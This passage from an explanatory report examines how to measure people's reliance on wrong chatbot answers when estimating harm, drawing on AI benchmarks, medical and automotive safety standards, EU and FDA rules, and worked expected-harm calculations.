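Comparing results before and after a release, as companies often do, is an unreliable way to judge a new version because other things can change at the same time. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during 2025, especially after May, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the people who gave ratings may also have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues could not say which of these caused the rise.

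If the developer instead assigns users to versions at random, the groups should differ only by chance. This also removes the need for a group without AI when the question is which version is safer. The share who would decide wrongly without AI is the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when the developer compares the effects of a wrong answer:

*Difference in effect = share who decide wrongly with version A − share who decide wrongly with version B*

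Both shares refer to cases in which the AI was wrong, so the developer has to identify those cases. The overall follow rate can hide a large change in how often users follow wrong answers. Suppose that 1% of answers are wrong, users follow 80% of the right ones, and a prominent link to the source lowers the follow rate for wrong answers from 60% to 40%. The overall follow rate falls only from 79.8% to 79.6%. The developer would need about 630,000 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If the link also made people slightly more willing to follow right answers, the overall rate might rise.

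If the developer compares only the wrong answers, about 95 per version would be enough. At an error rate of 1%, finding that many would mean checking about 9,500 answers per version. This is a lot of work but possible, particularly if a model checks the answers first and people review the ones it flags. The developer still needs a way to learn what users decided, such as a record of the final code or a follow-up survey.

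Random comparisons raise fewer ethical problems than planted errors, as long as the developer has no good reason to think either version is dangerous. It would be hard to defend withholding a warning that the developer already knows is effective.

### Privacy

To measure reliance well, a developer has to examine what people tell a chatbot about their health, money and relationships. Sharma and colleagues used a system called Clio so that no human had to read the raw conversations. In this system, a model extracts features such as the topic of each conversation, and software then groups similar conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*). Researchers see only descriptions of the groups. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no groups whose descriptions contained private data.

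This protection makes some of the other methods difficult. If its system shows only groups, a developer can't ask a user what happened next or warn one who received a wrong dose. Reviewers also can't easily check a classifier's mistakes without reading conversations. Clio's summaries can't fully replace reading them, because Sharma and colleagues found during development that the summaries did not always match the conversations.

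Asking for consent can reduce the conflict between privacy and accurate measurement. A company could use anonymous summaries for most users and ask a smaller group for permission to review their conversations and contact them later. It should ask for that permission separately, let people withdraw, and delete the link between names and conversations after the follow-up. It could then use the smaller group to measure how many real cases the classifier misses and correct the rate for everyone else.

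## Do existing evaluations and safety standards count the user's part?

Most AI evaluations count errors, or grade how serious they are, as if users followed every answer. No published AI score seems to multiply errors by a measured rate of reliance. Engineers who assess cars and medical devices account for what people do after a fault, though they often estimate it instead of measuring it.

### Counting errors

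AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a plain error count. Its questions cover six fields, including health, law and software engineering. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), each model gets a net score:

*Net score = percentage of questions answered correctly − percentage answered wrongly*

A model neither gains nor loses points when it declines to answer. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to confuse with the error rate. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so a model that answers most questions correctly but seldom declines the rest can have a low error rate and a high hallucination rate.

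The table shows two of the leading models on 1 November 2026. Figures with "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon came first because it gave far fewer wrong answers. It makes sense not to penalise a model for declining to answer, because people in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues often replaced their own "I don't know" with an answer the chatbot had made up. Neither model's error rate applies to everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models had learned to answer.

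A model loses one point for each wrong answer, whatever the question is about. A model that gets the dosing frequency of apixaban wrong loses as much as one that gets the date of a treaty wrong. The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone would believe the answer.

### Grading errors by severity

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded medical advice by how much harm it could do. They built 100 cases from written questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists, then made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice.

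For each case, the researchers listed actions that a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means leaving the action out could do severe harm, and a 1 means taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, and 7 and 3 mild harm. The final score weights severe errors at 24, moderate ones at 8 and mild ones at 1. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

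Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four specialised clinical tools. The advice could have done severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. For comparison, a plan that recommended nothing could have done severe harm in 37% of cases.

Grading errors by severity is much more informative than a plain error count, which would treat a missed emergency referral and an unnecessary blood test alike. But the weights don't measure how much each error harms patients. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of the models was stable around those values. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it gives no reason to think one severe error does as much harm as 24 mild ones.

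The scoring can also be lenient about doses. A recommendation for the right drug with the wrong dose or duration gets half credit, so a plan to give apixaban once a day might earn half the points for that item.

### Assuming that people follow the advice

The percentages for severe harm describe what could happen if a doctor applied the AI's advice directly. They assume that the doctor carries out any harmful recommendation and adds nothing that the AI left out. The second assumption is less likely to hold. For example, a doctor who gets a plan without a follow-up appointment may book one out of habit. Since most of the severe errors were omissions, the results depend heavily on this assumption.

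Wu and colleagues suggest that some omissions may be better described as human error if clinicians treat an AI's plan as complete and stop thinking. They also warn that their figures are not rates of harm in real clinics.

The researchers studied users in a separate trial, in which 101 US physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers graded the plans on the same severity-weighted scale as the AI systems. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems alone, partly because they left out good suggestions from the chatbot.

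This trial comes closer to measuring harm than anything else in the benchmark, because it grades what the doctor decided and includes a comparison without AI. But its result averages the effects of right and wrong advice from one model. The researchers compared the chats with the doctors' plans to see which good suggestions the doctors had left out, which is underreliance. They don't report how often doctors followed harmful suggestions. The trial also doesn't affect the scores of the models in the benchmark.

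Grading by physicians is slow and expensive. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes a faster method, in which a jury of language models rates medical answers on seven dimensions. These include psychological and economic harm, whereas Wu and colleagues told their physicians to consider only medical harm. The jury still doesn't assess what patients did with the answers.

A study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues includes the same assumption in its definition of a problematic answer. In February 2025, they asked five chatbots 50 questions each. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary user to ineffective treatment or harm "if followed without professional guidance". Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% were highly problematic.

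Press reports differ on the second figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* describes one in five of the wrong answers as dangerous. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of all answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The highly problematic answers were therefore about one in five of all answers and about two in five of the problematic ones.

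Tiller and colleagues chose topics that attract misinformation and worded their questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the 20% is not an error rate for ordinary health questions. The models they tested are also old now. One question was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. Someone who asks that may already drink raw milk, so a bad answer could change little even if it would be very harmful to follow.

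Tiller's definition assumes that no professional is involved, while developers' rules often assume that one is. For example, Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted decisions about diagnosis and patient care. Neither assumption fits all users, since only some see a doctor after asking a chatbot.

### A lifetime of following financial advice

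Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, took the assumption furthest, by simulating people who do what a chatbot tells them with their money for their whole adult lives. They asked 1,000 US adults to write a message to a chatbot describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing. The simulation then works as follows:

1. It starts with an imaginary 22-year-old who has a certain income, job status and savings.
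2. It picks a message that a real person in a similar position wrote, and replaces the details with the imaginary person's.
3. GPT-5.2 answers the message, then converts its advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The imaginary person follows the advice for a year. Their savings grow or shrink with the markets, and they may lose or change jobs.
5. The process repeats every year, up to a maximum age of 89.

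GPT-5.2's advice was mostly good. If people followed it, over 99% would own shares and nearly everyone over 30 would have substantial savings, whereas many of the people surveyed had little saved. But the advice also called for too sharp a cut in spending after a job loss, even for people with savings to draw on.

Small differences in advice added up over a lifetime. The model recommended putting less into shares when women wrote the messages. According to Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, this would leave women with about $50,000 less at age 60, or 4% of their wealth. The model also recommended lower saving rates to people who had never used AI for financial advice, which would cost them almost $100,000.

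These figures apply only if people follow the advice every year. If a quarter of men and women did so and everyone else ignored it, the advice would create an average gap of about $12,500 between men and women. Choukhmane told Vereckey that very little is known about whether people act on such advice. Choukhmane and colleagues note that the effect on households depends on both the advice and how strongly people respond to it, and that they studied only the advice.

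Even a good estimate of how many people follow the advice might not be enough to correct the results, because people can follow only part of it. Someone who buys shares as the chatbot suggests, but doesn't build up the cash savings it also recommends, may have to sell at a loss if they lose their job. They could end up worse off than someone who followed all of the advice or none of it.

### Failure mode analysis

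Safety engineers have long had to decide how to account for the people who use a product. They would assess the chatbot's answer "take apixaban once a day" quite differently depending on which of their methods they used.

In failure mode and effects analysis, which is common in manufacturing, a team lists the ways a product can fail and ranks each from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the result would be, occurrence is how often the failure happens, and detection is how likely the failure is to go unnoticed, where 10 means least likely to be caught. The team multiplies the three ranks to get a risk priority number. The ranks below are invented for illustration.

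| Error | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Once a day", patient alone at home | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| "Once a day", pharmacist checks the dose | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Wrong opening hours for the pharmacy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

Scores of 216 and 54 don't show that the first error is four times as bad as the second, because the ranks behind them only put things in order. A detection rank of 8 doesn't mean that an error is four times as likely to slip through as one ranked 2. Those two ranks could describe a case where patients alone miss the error 90% of the time and pharmacists miss it 1% of the time, which would make the first risk 90 times as large. They could also describe miss rates of 60% and 30%, which would make it only twice as large.

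Multiplying the ranks can even put risks in the wrong order. In the table, a wrong closing time ranks above a possible stroke. In 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced multiplication in their joint handbook with a table that sorts combinations of ranks into high, medium and low priority, with the most emphasis on severity.

The user's part is also easy to leave out because detection normally means the manufacturer's own checks, such as inspecting a component before it leaves the factory. The example above treats the patient or the pharmacist as the inspector, but a team that used the usual meaning would ask only whether the developer's filters catch the error before it appears on the screen.

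### Medical devices and cars

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, avoids ranks if manufacturers have real probabilities. They can split the chance of harm in two. The first part, *P₁*, is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, meaning that someone is exposed to the hazard. The second, *P₂*, is the chance that this situation leads to harm:

*Probability of harm = P₁ × P₂*

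The manufacturer then considers this probability together with the severity of the harm.

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers about apixaban are wrong, 20% of the people who get a wrong answer skip their evening tablets, and 0.5% of those people have a clot as a result. If the hazardous situation is a patient skipping tablets, *P₁* is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2% and *P₂* is 0.5%. If the hazardous situation is a wrong answer on the screen, *P₁* is 1% and *P₂* is 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.1%. Either way, one answer in 100,000 leads to a clot. The user's behaviour can therefore go in either *P₁* or *P₂*, as long as the manufacturer doesn't count it twice or leave it out.

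The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer can't dismiss the risk by saying that the man should have read the leaflet. To reduce a risk, manufacturers must try a safer design first, then protective features, and only then warnings and training. The evidence on chatbots supports this order, since general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have often had little effect on what people do.

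The probability that software will fail is hard to estimate. Under IEC 62304, a related standard for medical software, manufacturers decide how strict the development process must be by assuming that the software will fail and considering what could follow. AI evaluators usually do the opposite, measuring how often the system fails and assuming what happens next.

Carmakers rate the user's part directly. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, they rate each dangerous event on severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, such as driving on ice. Controllability is whether the driver or other people nearby can avoid the harm by reacting in time:

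| Class | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% |

A lookup table then combines the three ratings into a safety level. If a fault could kill and is hard to control, the level rises from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest, as exposure increases. The failure rate isn't one of the ratings, but the safety level affects it by determining how much the carmaker must do to prevent failures. A fault therefore has to be rarer if drivers can do less about it.

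In most of the chatbot experiments, far fewer than 90% of people rejected a wrong answer. By the same thresholds, the wrong answer "once a day" would probably be in class C3. The exposure rating would be low for a general chatbot, which seldom gets questions about apixaban, and high for one that a pharmacy provides to patients on blood thinners. The pharmacy's chatbot would therefore have to meet much stricter standards for the same wrong sentence.

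Of these methods, controllability comes closest to a measured follow rate, because carmakers can test it by causing a sudden fault while someone drives on a track or in a simulator. But a driver usually feels the car pull to one side, whereas the man who skips his evening tablet may notice nothing until he has a stroke.

### Medication errors and software flaws

The NCC MERP index of medication errors takes account of what happened after the error. The same answer from the chatbot could end up in any of these categories:

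| What happens after he reads "once a day" | Category |
|---|---|
| He takes both tablets anyway | B: the error did not reach the patient |
| He skips the evening tablets and stays well | C: it reached the patient but did no harm |
| He tells his doctor, who monitors him to make sure he is unharmed | D: it required monitoring |
| He has a clot, goes to hospital and recovers | F: temporary harm and a hospital stay |
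| He dies of a stroke | I: the error may have contributed to a death |

An index like this is useful for recording what happened, and it counts the user's part without anyone having to estimate it. It can't score an answer before release, because the category depends on later events.

Security experts rate the severity of a software flaw separately from the likelihood that someone will exploit it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which most of the software industry uses, gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10 for severity alone. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. A company can use both numbers to decide what to fix first.

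The base score takes some account of users. A flaw gets a lower score if an attack works only when somebody does something, such as opening a file. But the score doesn't account for how many users would do it.

On a similar system, the answer "once a day" would get a high severity score because it could lead to a fatal stroke, though the score would be somewhat lower because the patient has to act on it. The developer would separately report the share of patients who follow such an answer. If a new warning halved that share, the severity score would stay the same, so more careful users wouldn't make the answer look less dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because security scores deal with attackers who look for flaws, while a wrong dose can cause harm without an attacker.

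### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of it. But awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice still lowered the scores of the doctors trained in AI in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong output.

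The EU AI Act's rules on reporting harm are broader, because they can apply even when a person's decision comes between the error and the harm. *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including those to which the system leads only indirectly. The European Commission's draft guidance on this duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of a wrong medical analysis that does harm only after a clinician acts on it, which the provider would still have to report.

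The Commission's test and the effect of a wrong answer both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But an incident report concerns one person rather than a group. If a chatbot only confirmed what a man already believed about his dose, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused his stroke. Many everyday chatbots also don't count as high-risk systems, although Latham & Watkins point to a separate reporting duty under Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

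The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device. Software that gives recommendations to health professionals can avoid regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The agency cites automation bias as a reason for this requirement and notes that the bias increases when people have to act urgently. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore doesn't meet the criterion.

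Under this guidance, which isn't legally binding, FDA considers whether a professional can check the recommendation, not whether professionals do. People don't always check when they can, as with the pilots who believed the false fire warning. FDA says developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but it doesn't ask for a follow rate.

Another criterion is that the software must support a professional's judgement, not replace it. FDA accepts a list of possible diagnoses or treatments as meeting this criterion, even if the software ranks them by priority. But offering more options doesn't guarantee that people will think harder about them. The radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice far more often when they saw a list of five diagnoses than when they saw a single one, though the list may not have been the only reason.

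Software that gives such recommendations to patients counts as a device, although FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some types. The exemption for professionals therefore doesn't cover the man who asked about apixaban, but whether FDA would regulate his chatbot depends largely on what its maker intends it for.

FDA is also considering new rules for devices that use generative AI, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework would rate a device on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The independence rating is only a rough guide to the user's part. A chatbot that gives patients information and leaves the decision to them acts less independently than a system that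 orders drugs itself, but if nearly every patient follows the chatbot's advice, a wrong dose from it would reach almost as many people as one from the ordering system.

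## How is expected harm calculated when reliance is included?

To calculate expected harm, an analyst multiplies the number of answers by the chance of an error, the effect of that error on decisions, the chance that nobody catches the mistake in time, and the average loss if nobody does. Some errors are more common, more believable or more costly than others, so the analyst does this for each type of error and adds the results:

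*Expected harm = N × Σₖ (eₖ × rₖ × uₖ × Lₖ)*

The symbol Σₖ means "add up over every type of error". The table explains the terms and gives invented values for one type of error, in which a medicines chatbot tells patients to take apixaban once a day instead of twice. The unit of loss is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year of life in full health.

| Term | Meaning | Unit | Invented value |
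|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | Answers given | Answers per year | 1,000,000 |
| *e* | Error rate for this type of error | Errors per answer | 0.001 |
| *r* | Effect of a wrong answer | Extra wrong decisions per error | 0.20 |
| *u* | Chance that nobody catches the mistake before it does damage | Uncaught mistakes per wrong decision | 0.80 |
| *L* | Average loss | QALYs per uncaught mistake | 0.0175 |

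The million answers include 1,000 errors, which cause 200 extra wrong decisions, and nobody catches 160 of those. The average loss per uncaught decision is 0.005 × 3.5 = 0.0175 QALYs, assuming that 0.5% of these patients have a clot and lose 3.5 QALYs each. The total loss is 160 × 0.0175 = 2.8 QALYs a year.

Engineers call a chain like this an event tree. The first large-scale use was a 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). For AI, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes a simpler sum, the probability of each harm times its severity. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) includes a similar sum in its method for comparing chatbot systems. Neither sum has a separate term for reliance, so an analyst would have to include it in the probability or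 severity of the harm.

### A real calculation of the same kind

Jones, Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines*, used a similar chain to compare two sets of instructions for British nurses on giving voriconazole, an antifungal drug, into a vein. One set was already in use, and the other had been revised after interviews showed what nurses misunderstood. In an earlier simulation, 273 nurses had each followed one set, assigned at random, while observers recorded 11 types of error.

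With the existing instructions, about 81% of doses contained an error. Under the model's assumptions, 77.5% of errors went undetected and 9.6% of those did harm. Over five years and 20,000 doses, this gives 20,000 × 0.807 × 0.775 × 0.096, or about 1,200 harmful errors. The calculation has no separate term for reliance because the observers recorded what nurses did, not whether the instructions were right. An AI developer who can observe users' decisions could also leave out the reliance term, as long as there is a comparison group.

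The revised instructions reduced harmful errors by about a third, from 1,202 to 792. The estimated health loss fell by much more, from 239 QALYs to 91, mainly because severe errors became rarer. The estimated drop in health loss is uncertain because the simulation produced only about five severe errors with the old instructions and one with the new. The 95% range for the difference runs from 25 QALYs lost to 406 gained.

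### Why the loss needs a true scale

In the voriconazole model, minor harm meant a loss of 0.004 QALYs, moderate harm 0.035 and severe harm 3.50, so a severe case counted as 875 times as bad as a minor one. If the researchers had scored the three levels 1, 2 and 3 instead, a severe case would have counted as only three times as bad, and the total would have had no unit.

Even a true scale can leave out most of the harm. Treating a severe case cost the health service £1,846, only about 15 times the £124 for a minor one, because treatment costs don't include the patient's lost health. The researchers combined treatment costs with lost health by valuing a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at £20,000. The QALY figures are rough because they came from limited data and an earlier research team's judgement, but anyone who disagrees can substitute other values.

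Abbas and colleagues argue that the loss should include harm to everyone affected, not just what the company has to pay. Otherwise a system could look safe because the people it harms have no claim to compensation. They leave out of the sum any harm that nobody can reasonably price, and set a maximum probability for it instead.

Reliance still matters for such a limit. In the apixaban example, *e × r × u* is 0.001 × 0.20 × 0.80, or 16 uncaught mistakes per 100,000 answers. A developer can compare that rate with a limit without putting a value on a stroke. Limits also help because an extreme harm can have a low average if it is very unlikely, which Gasiola and colleagues call the blind spot of expected risk.

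### Invented example 1: fewer errors, more harm

Suppose system A gives wrong answers 5% of the time, and each wrong answer leads to 0.10 extra wrong decisions on average. System B is wrong only 2% of the time, but its errors are harder to spot, and each one leads to 0.40 extra wrong decisions on average.

| | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Effect | Wrong actions caused per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 0.10 | 5 |
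| System B | 20 | 0.40 | 8 |

System B makes 60% fewer errors but causes 60% more wrong actions. For B to do no more harm than A, its effect would have to fall to 0.25.

This ranking assumes that people catch the same share of mistakes with both systems and that each uncaught mistake costs the same. If nobody caught any mistakes, and each one cost £200 with A and £100 with B, the losses would be £1,000 and £800, so B would be safer instead.

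The formula also leaves out the mistakes that right answers prevent. If each right answer prevented 0.10 wrong decisions on average, A would prevent 95 per 1,000 answers and B would prevent 98. After subtracting the wrong actions each system causes, both would prevent a net 90. Choosing between products therefore requires estimating the benefits as well as the harm.

### Invented example 2: the believable errors dominate

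Suppose 4% of a chatbot's answers contain an obvious error with an effect of 0.05, and another 1% contain a plausible error with an effect of 0.60. Out of 1,000 answers, the obvious errors cause 40 × 0.05 = 2 wrong actions and the plausible ones cause 10 × 0.60 = 6, for a total of 8.

Multiplying the error rate by the acceptance rate for all answers can overstate the number of mistakes that wrong answers cause. If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong and users accept 90% of all answers, the result is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 45, which is more than five times too high. The 90% mostly describes right answers and, like any follow rate, includes people who would have made the same mistake anyway.

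In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people accepted 69.5% of all advice and about 61% of wrong advice, so using the overall rate instead of the rate for wrong advice would have made little difference to the harm estimate. It makes a large difference when most errors are easy to spot, as in this example.

An average effect also gives wrong predictions when the mix of errors changes. In the example, the average is 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16. If the developer removed every obvious error, the error rate would fall by 80%, from 5% to 1%. Using the old average, an analyst would predict 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 wrong actions from the 10 remaining errors. The actual number would be 6, only 25% lower than before, because people are more likely to believe the remaining errors.

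Most of the errors an AI makes in practice can be believable ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes 59 confirmed errors in answers about heart disease. Most were near misses, and 42% involved a wrong numerical threshold. A slightly wrong threshold is hard to notice without opening the guideline. The audit didn't test whether doctors would act on these errors, so it can't be used to estimate their effect on decisions, but it suggests which types of error to measure separately.

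Believable errors may also be more serious. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees were 55% accurate at detecting AI errors overall but 44.2% in complex cases. If mistakes in complex cases also cause greater losses, multiplying the average effect by the average loss will underestimate the harm.

### Invented example 3: uncertainty about reliance

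Suppose between 1.5% and 2.5% of answers are wrong and the effect is between 0.1 and 0.5. The lowest result is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 wrong actions per 1,000 answers, and the highest is 25 × 0.5 = 12.5.

| What the analyst knows | Wrong actions per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Only the two ranges | 1.5 to 12.5 |
| The error rate is exactly 2% | 2 to 10 |
| The effect is exactly 0.3 | 4.5 to 7.5 |

Most of the spread in the result comes from reliance, so a good experiment on users would narrow it far more than checking thousands more answers to measure the error rate more precisely.

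The extremes are unlikely because both values would have to be at the end of their ranges. Analysts usually estimate how likely different results are with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain term, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in the two ranges is equally likely and the terms are independent, the average is 6 wrong actions, and 90% of results fall between about 2.3 and 10.3. Uncertainty about the effect accounts for about 86% of the variance.

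The analyst should test whether *e* and *r* are independent. If models with lower error rates also make more believable errors, low values of *e* should go with high values of *r*. Jackson and colleagues point out that simple risk models often treat such factors as independent, whereas a Bayesian network can represent how one depends on another. For a chatbot with a few types of error, it may be enough to calculate the harm from each type separately, as in the second example.

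More precision is useful only if it could change a decision. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes a choice between sites in which better data on two inputs would have greatly reduced the uncertainty about exposure. The data would not have changed the choice, because the same site was best whatever the results. In the third example, a company that would accept up to 15 wrong actions per 1,000 answers doesn't need to measure reliance more precisely. If its limit is 5, whether it releases the product could depend on the effect of a wrong answer.

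### Where the numbers come from

The error rate should come from a random sample of answers that people received in normal use, checked by experts and sorted by type. An automatic checker can flag possible errors, but experts have to confirm them. Of the 160 items flagged in the cardiology audit, 59 were real errors and 75 were mistakes by the checker.

If experts check 300 answers and find no errors of a given type, the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 1%. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this by collecting little data and reporting a risk of zero. They suggest that a cautious analyst could use the upper end of the plausible range. The voriconazole researchers instead gave every type of error a small starting probability, even types the observers had never seen.

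An analyst has to measure the effect of a wrong answer, compared with people who had no AI, over the same kind of cases they count. In Shaw and Nave's first study, the effect was 14.3 points across all questions where a chatbot with a wrong answer was available, but about 27 points across those where people opened it. A company that counts answers shown to users would need the higher figure.

The chance that nobody catches the mistake should cover only what happens after the user decides. If a patient reads the leaflet and rejects the chatbot's answer, a well-designed experiment already includes that in the effect, so counting it again would understate the harm. For someone alone at home, the chance may be close to 1. If somebody else checks, the analyst needs a rate for that specific check. For example, the 77.5% in the voriconazole model is for a second nurse checking a dose.

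The average loss per error must include errors that do no harm. *Preventable medication harm across health care settings* cites estimates of 237 million medication errors a year in England, with preventable drug reactions causing 712 deaths and costing the health service £98.5 million. That is about 42 pence per error and one death per 333,000 errors. An analyst shouldn't multiply the 42 pence by the chance that nobody catches an error, because the 237 million may already include errors that somebody caught.

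If no data exist for a term, experts can estimate it. In the template used in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they give a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate, which provides a range for the simulation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that experts can be biased too, for example by giving too much weight to a recent failure that got a lot of attention.

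Finally, multiplying the rate by the number of answers gives a total. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, and repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure because the total depends on which one is used. The total also depends on the period covered. If one answer in 100,000 leads to a clot, the risk from a single answer is tiny, but a chatbot that gives a million such answers a year will cause about ten clots a year.

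### When only a follow rate is known

The follow rate for wrong advice is usually an upper limit on the effect, because a wrong answer seldom causes a mistake by someone who rejects it. A better estimate leaves out followers who would have been wrong anyway:

*Effect ≈ follow rate for wrong advice × share of followers who would have been right without it*

The last share is rarely available. An analyst can use the accuracy of people working without AI instead, but the result will probably still be too high, because people who already lean towards the wrong answer are more likely to follow it. Two earlier experiments show the size of the problem.

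| Experiment | Follow rate, wrong advice | Accuracy without AI | Estimated effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, trick questions (all questions, including those where people didn't ask) | 42% | 45.8% | 19 points | 14 points |
| Greubel and colleagues, fund providers | 65.6% | 63.7% | 42 points | 29 points |

The estimates are about a third to two fifths too high, but they are still much better than the follow rates themselves. If even the accuracy without AI is unknown, the analyst should report a range from zero to the follow rate.

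Zero is a realistic lower limit for the estimated harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's wrong answers adopted them more often than not. Yet on the 76 questions the model got wrong, one form of assistance left people 5.3 points more accurate than working alone, though this difference could be due to chance. The questions were probably hard enough that many people would have been wrong anyway.

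The effect is a net figure, so it can also understate harm. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count harm whenever someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system, and they don't subtract the cases where the system helps. They studied systems that limit people to a shortlist of answers, but the distinction between net harm and harm counted this way also applies to chatbots.

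In Shaw and Nave's first study, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong, so the share of answers that went from right to wrong could be anywhere from 14.3% to 45.8%. It could be 45.8% only if every right answer given when the chatbot was wrong came from someone who would otherwise have got that question wrong, which is hard to believe. Straitouri and colleagues needed extra assumptions to estimate this share, the strongest of which can't be tested by experiment. The net drop of 14.3 percentage points is enough to calculate expected harm if the mistakes people avoid would have done as much harm as the ones they make.

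### Checks that fail together

If a pharmacist misses 10% of wrong doses and a nurse misses 10%, together they miss 1% only if their mistakes are independent. They may not be. Both could be tired, or the nurse could look less carefully because the pharmacist has already approved the dose.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, explain how analysts of nuclear plants handle this. Their formula is equivalent to:

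*Chance that the second check fails after the first has failed = d + (1 − d) × k*

Here *k* is the chance that the second check would fail on its own, and *d* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The table applies the method's five standard levels to the pharmacist and the nurse.

| Dependence | *d* | Second check fails after the first | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
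| Low | 0.05 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 0.50 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

An uncaught mistake is 5.5 times as likely under high dependence as under independence. The standard levels have no documented basis, and the original handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Yang and Park estimated *d* for eight pairs of actions by students on a simulated reactor and got values from about 0.20 to 1. Each estimate is very rough because it is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed.

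For a chatbot, the analyst can at least ask where the second check gets its information. If the man's daughter checks his apixaban dose by asking the same chatbot, she will probably get the same wrong answer. A pharmacist who reads the original prescription is a much more independent check.

### User groups and stakes

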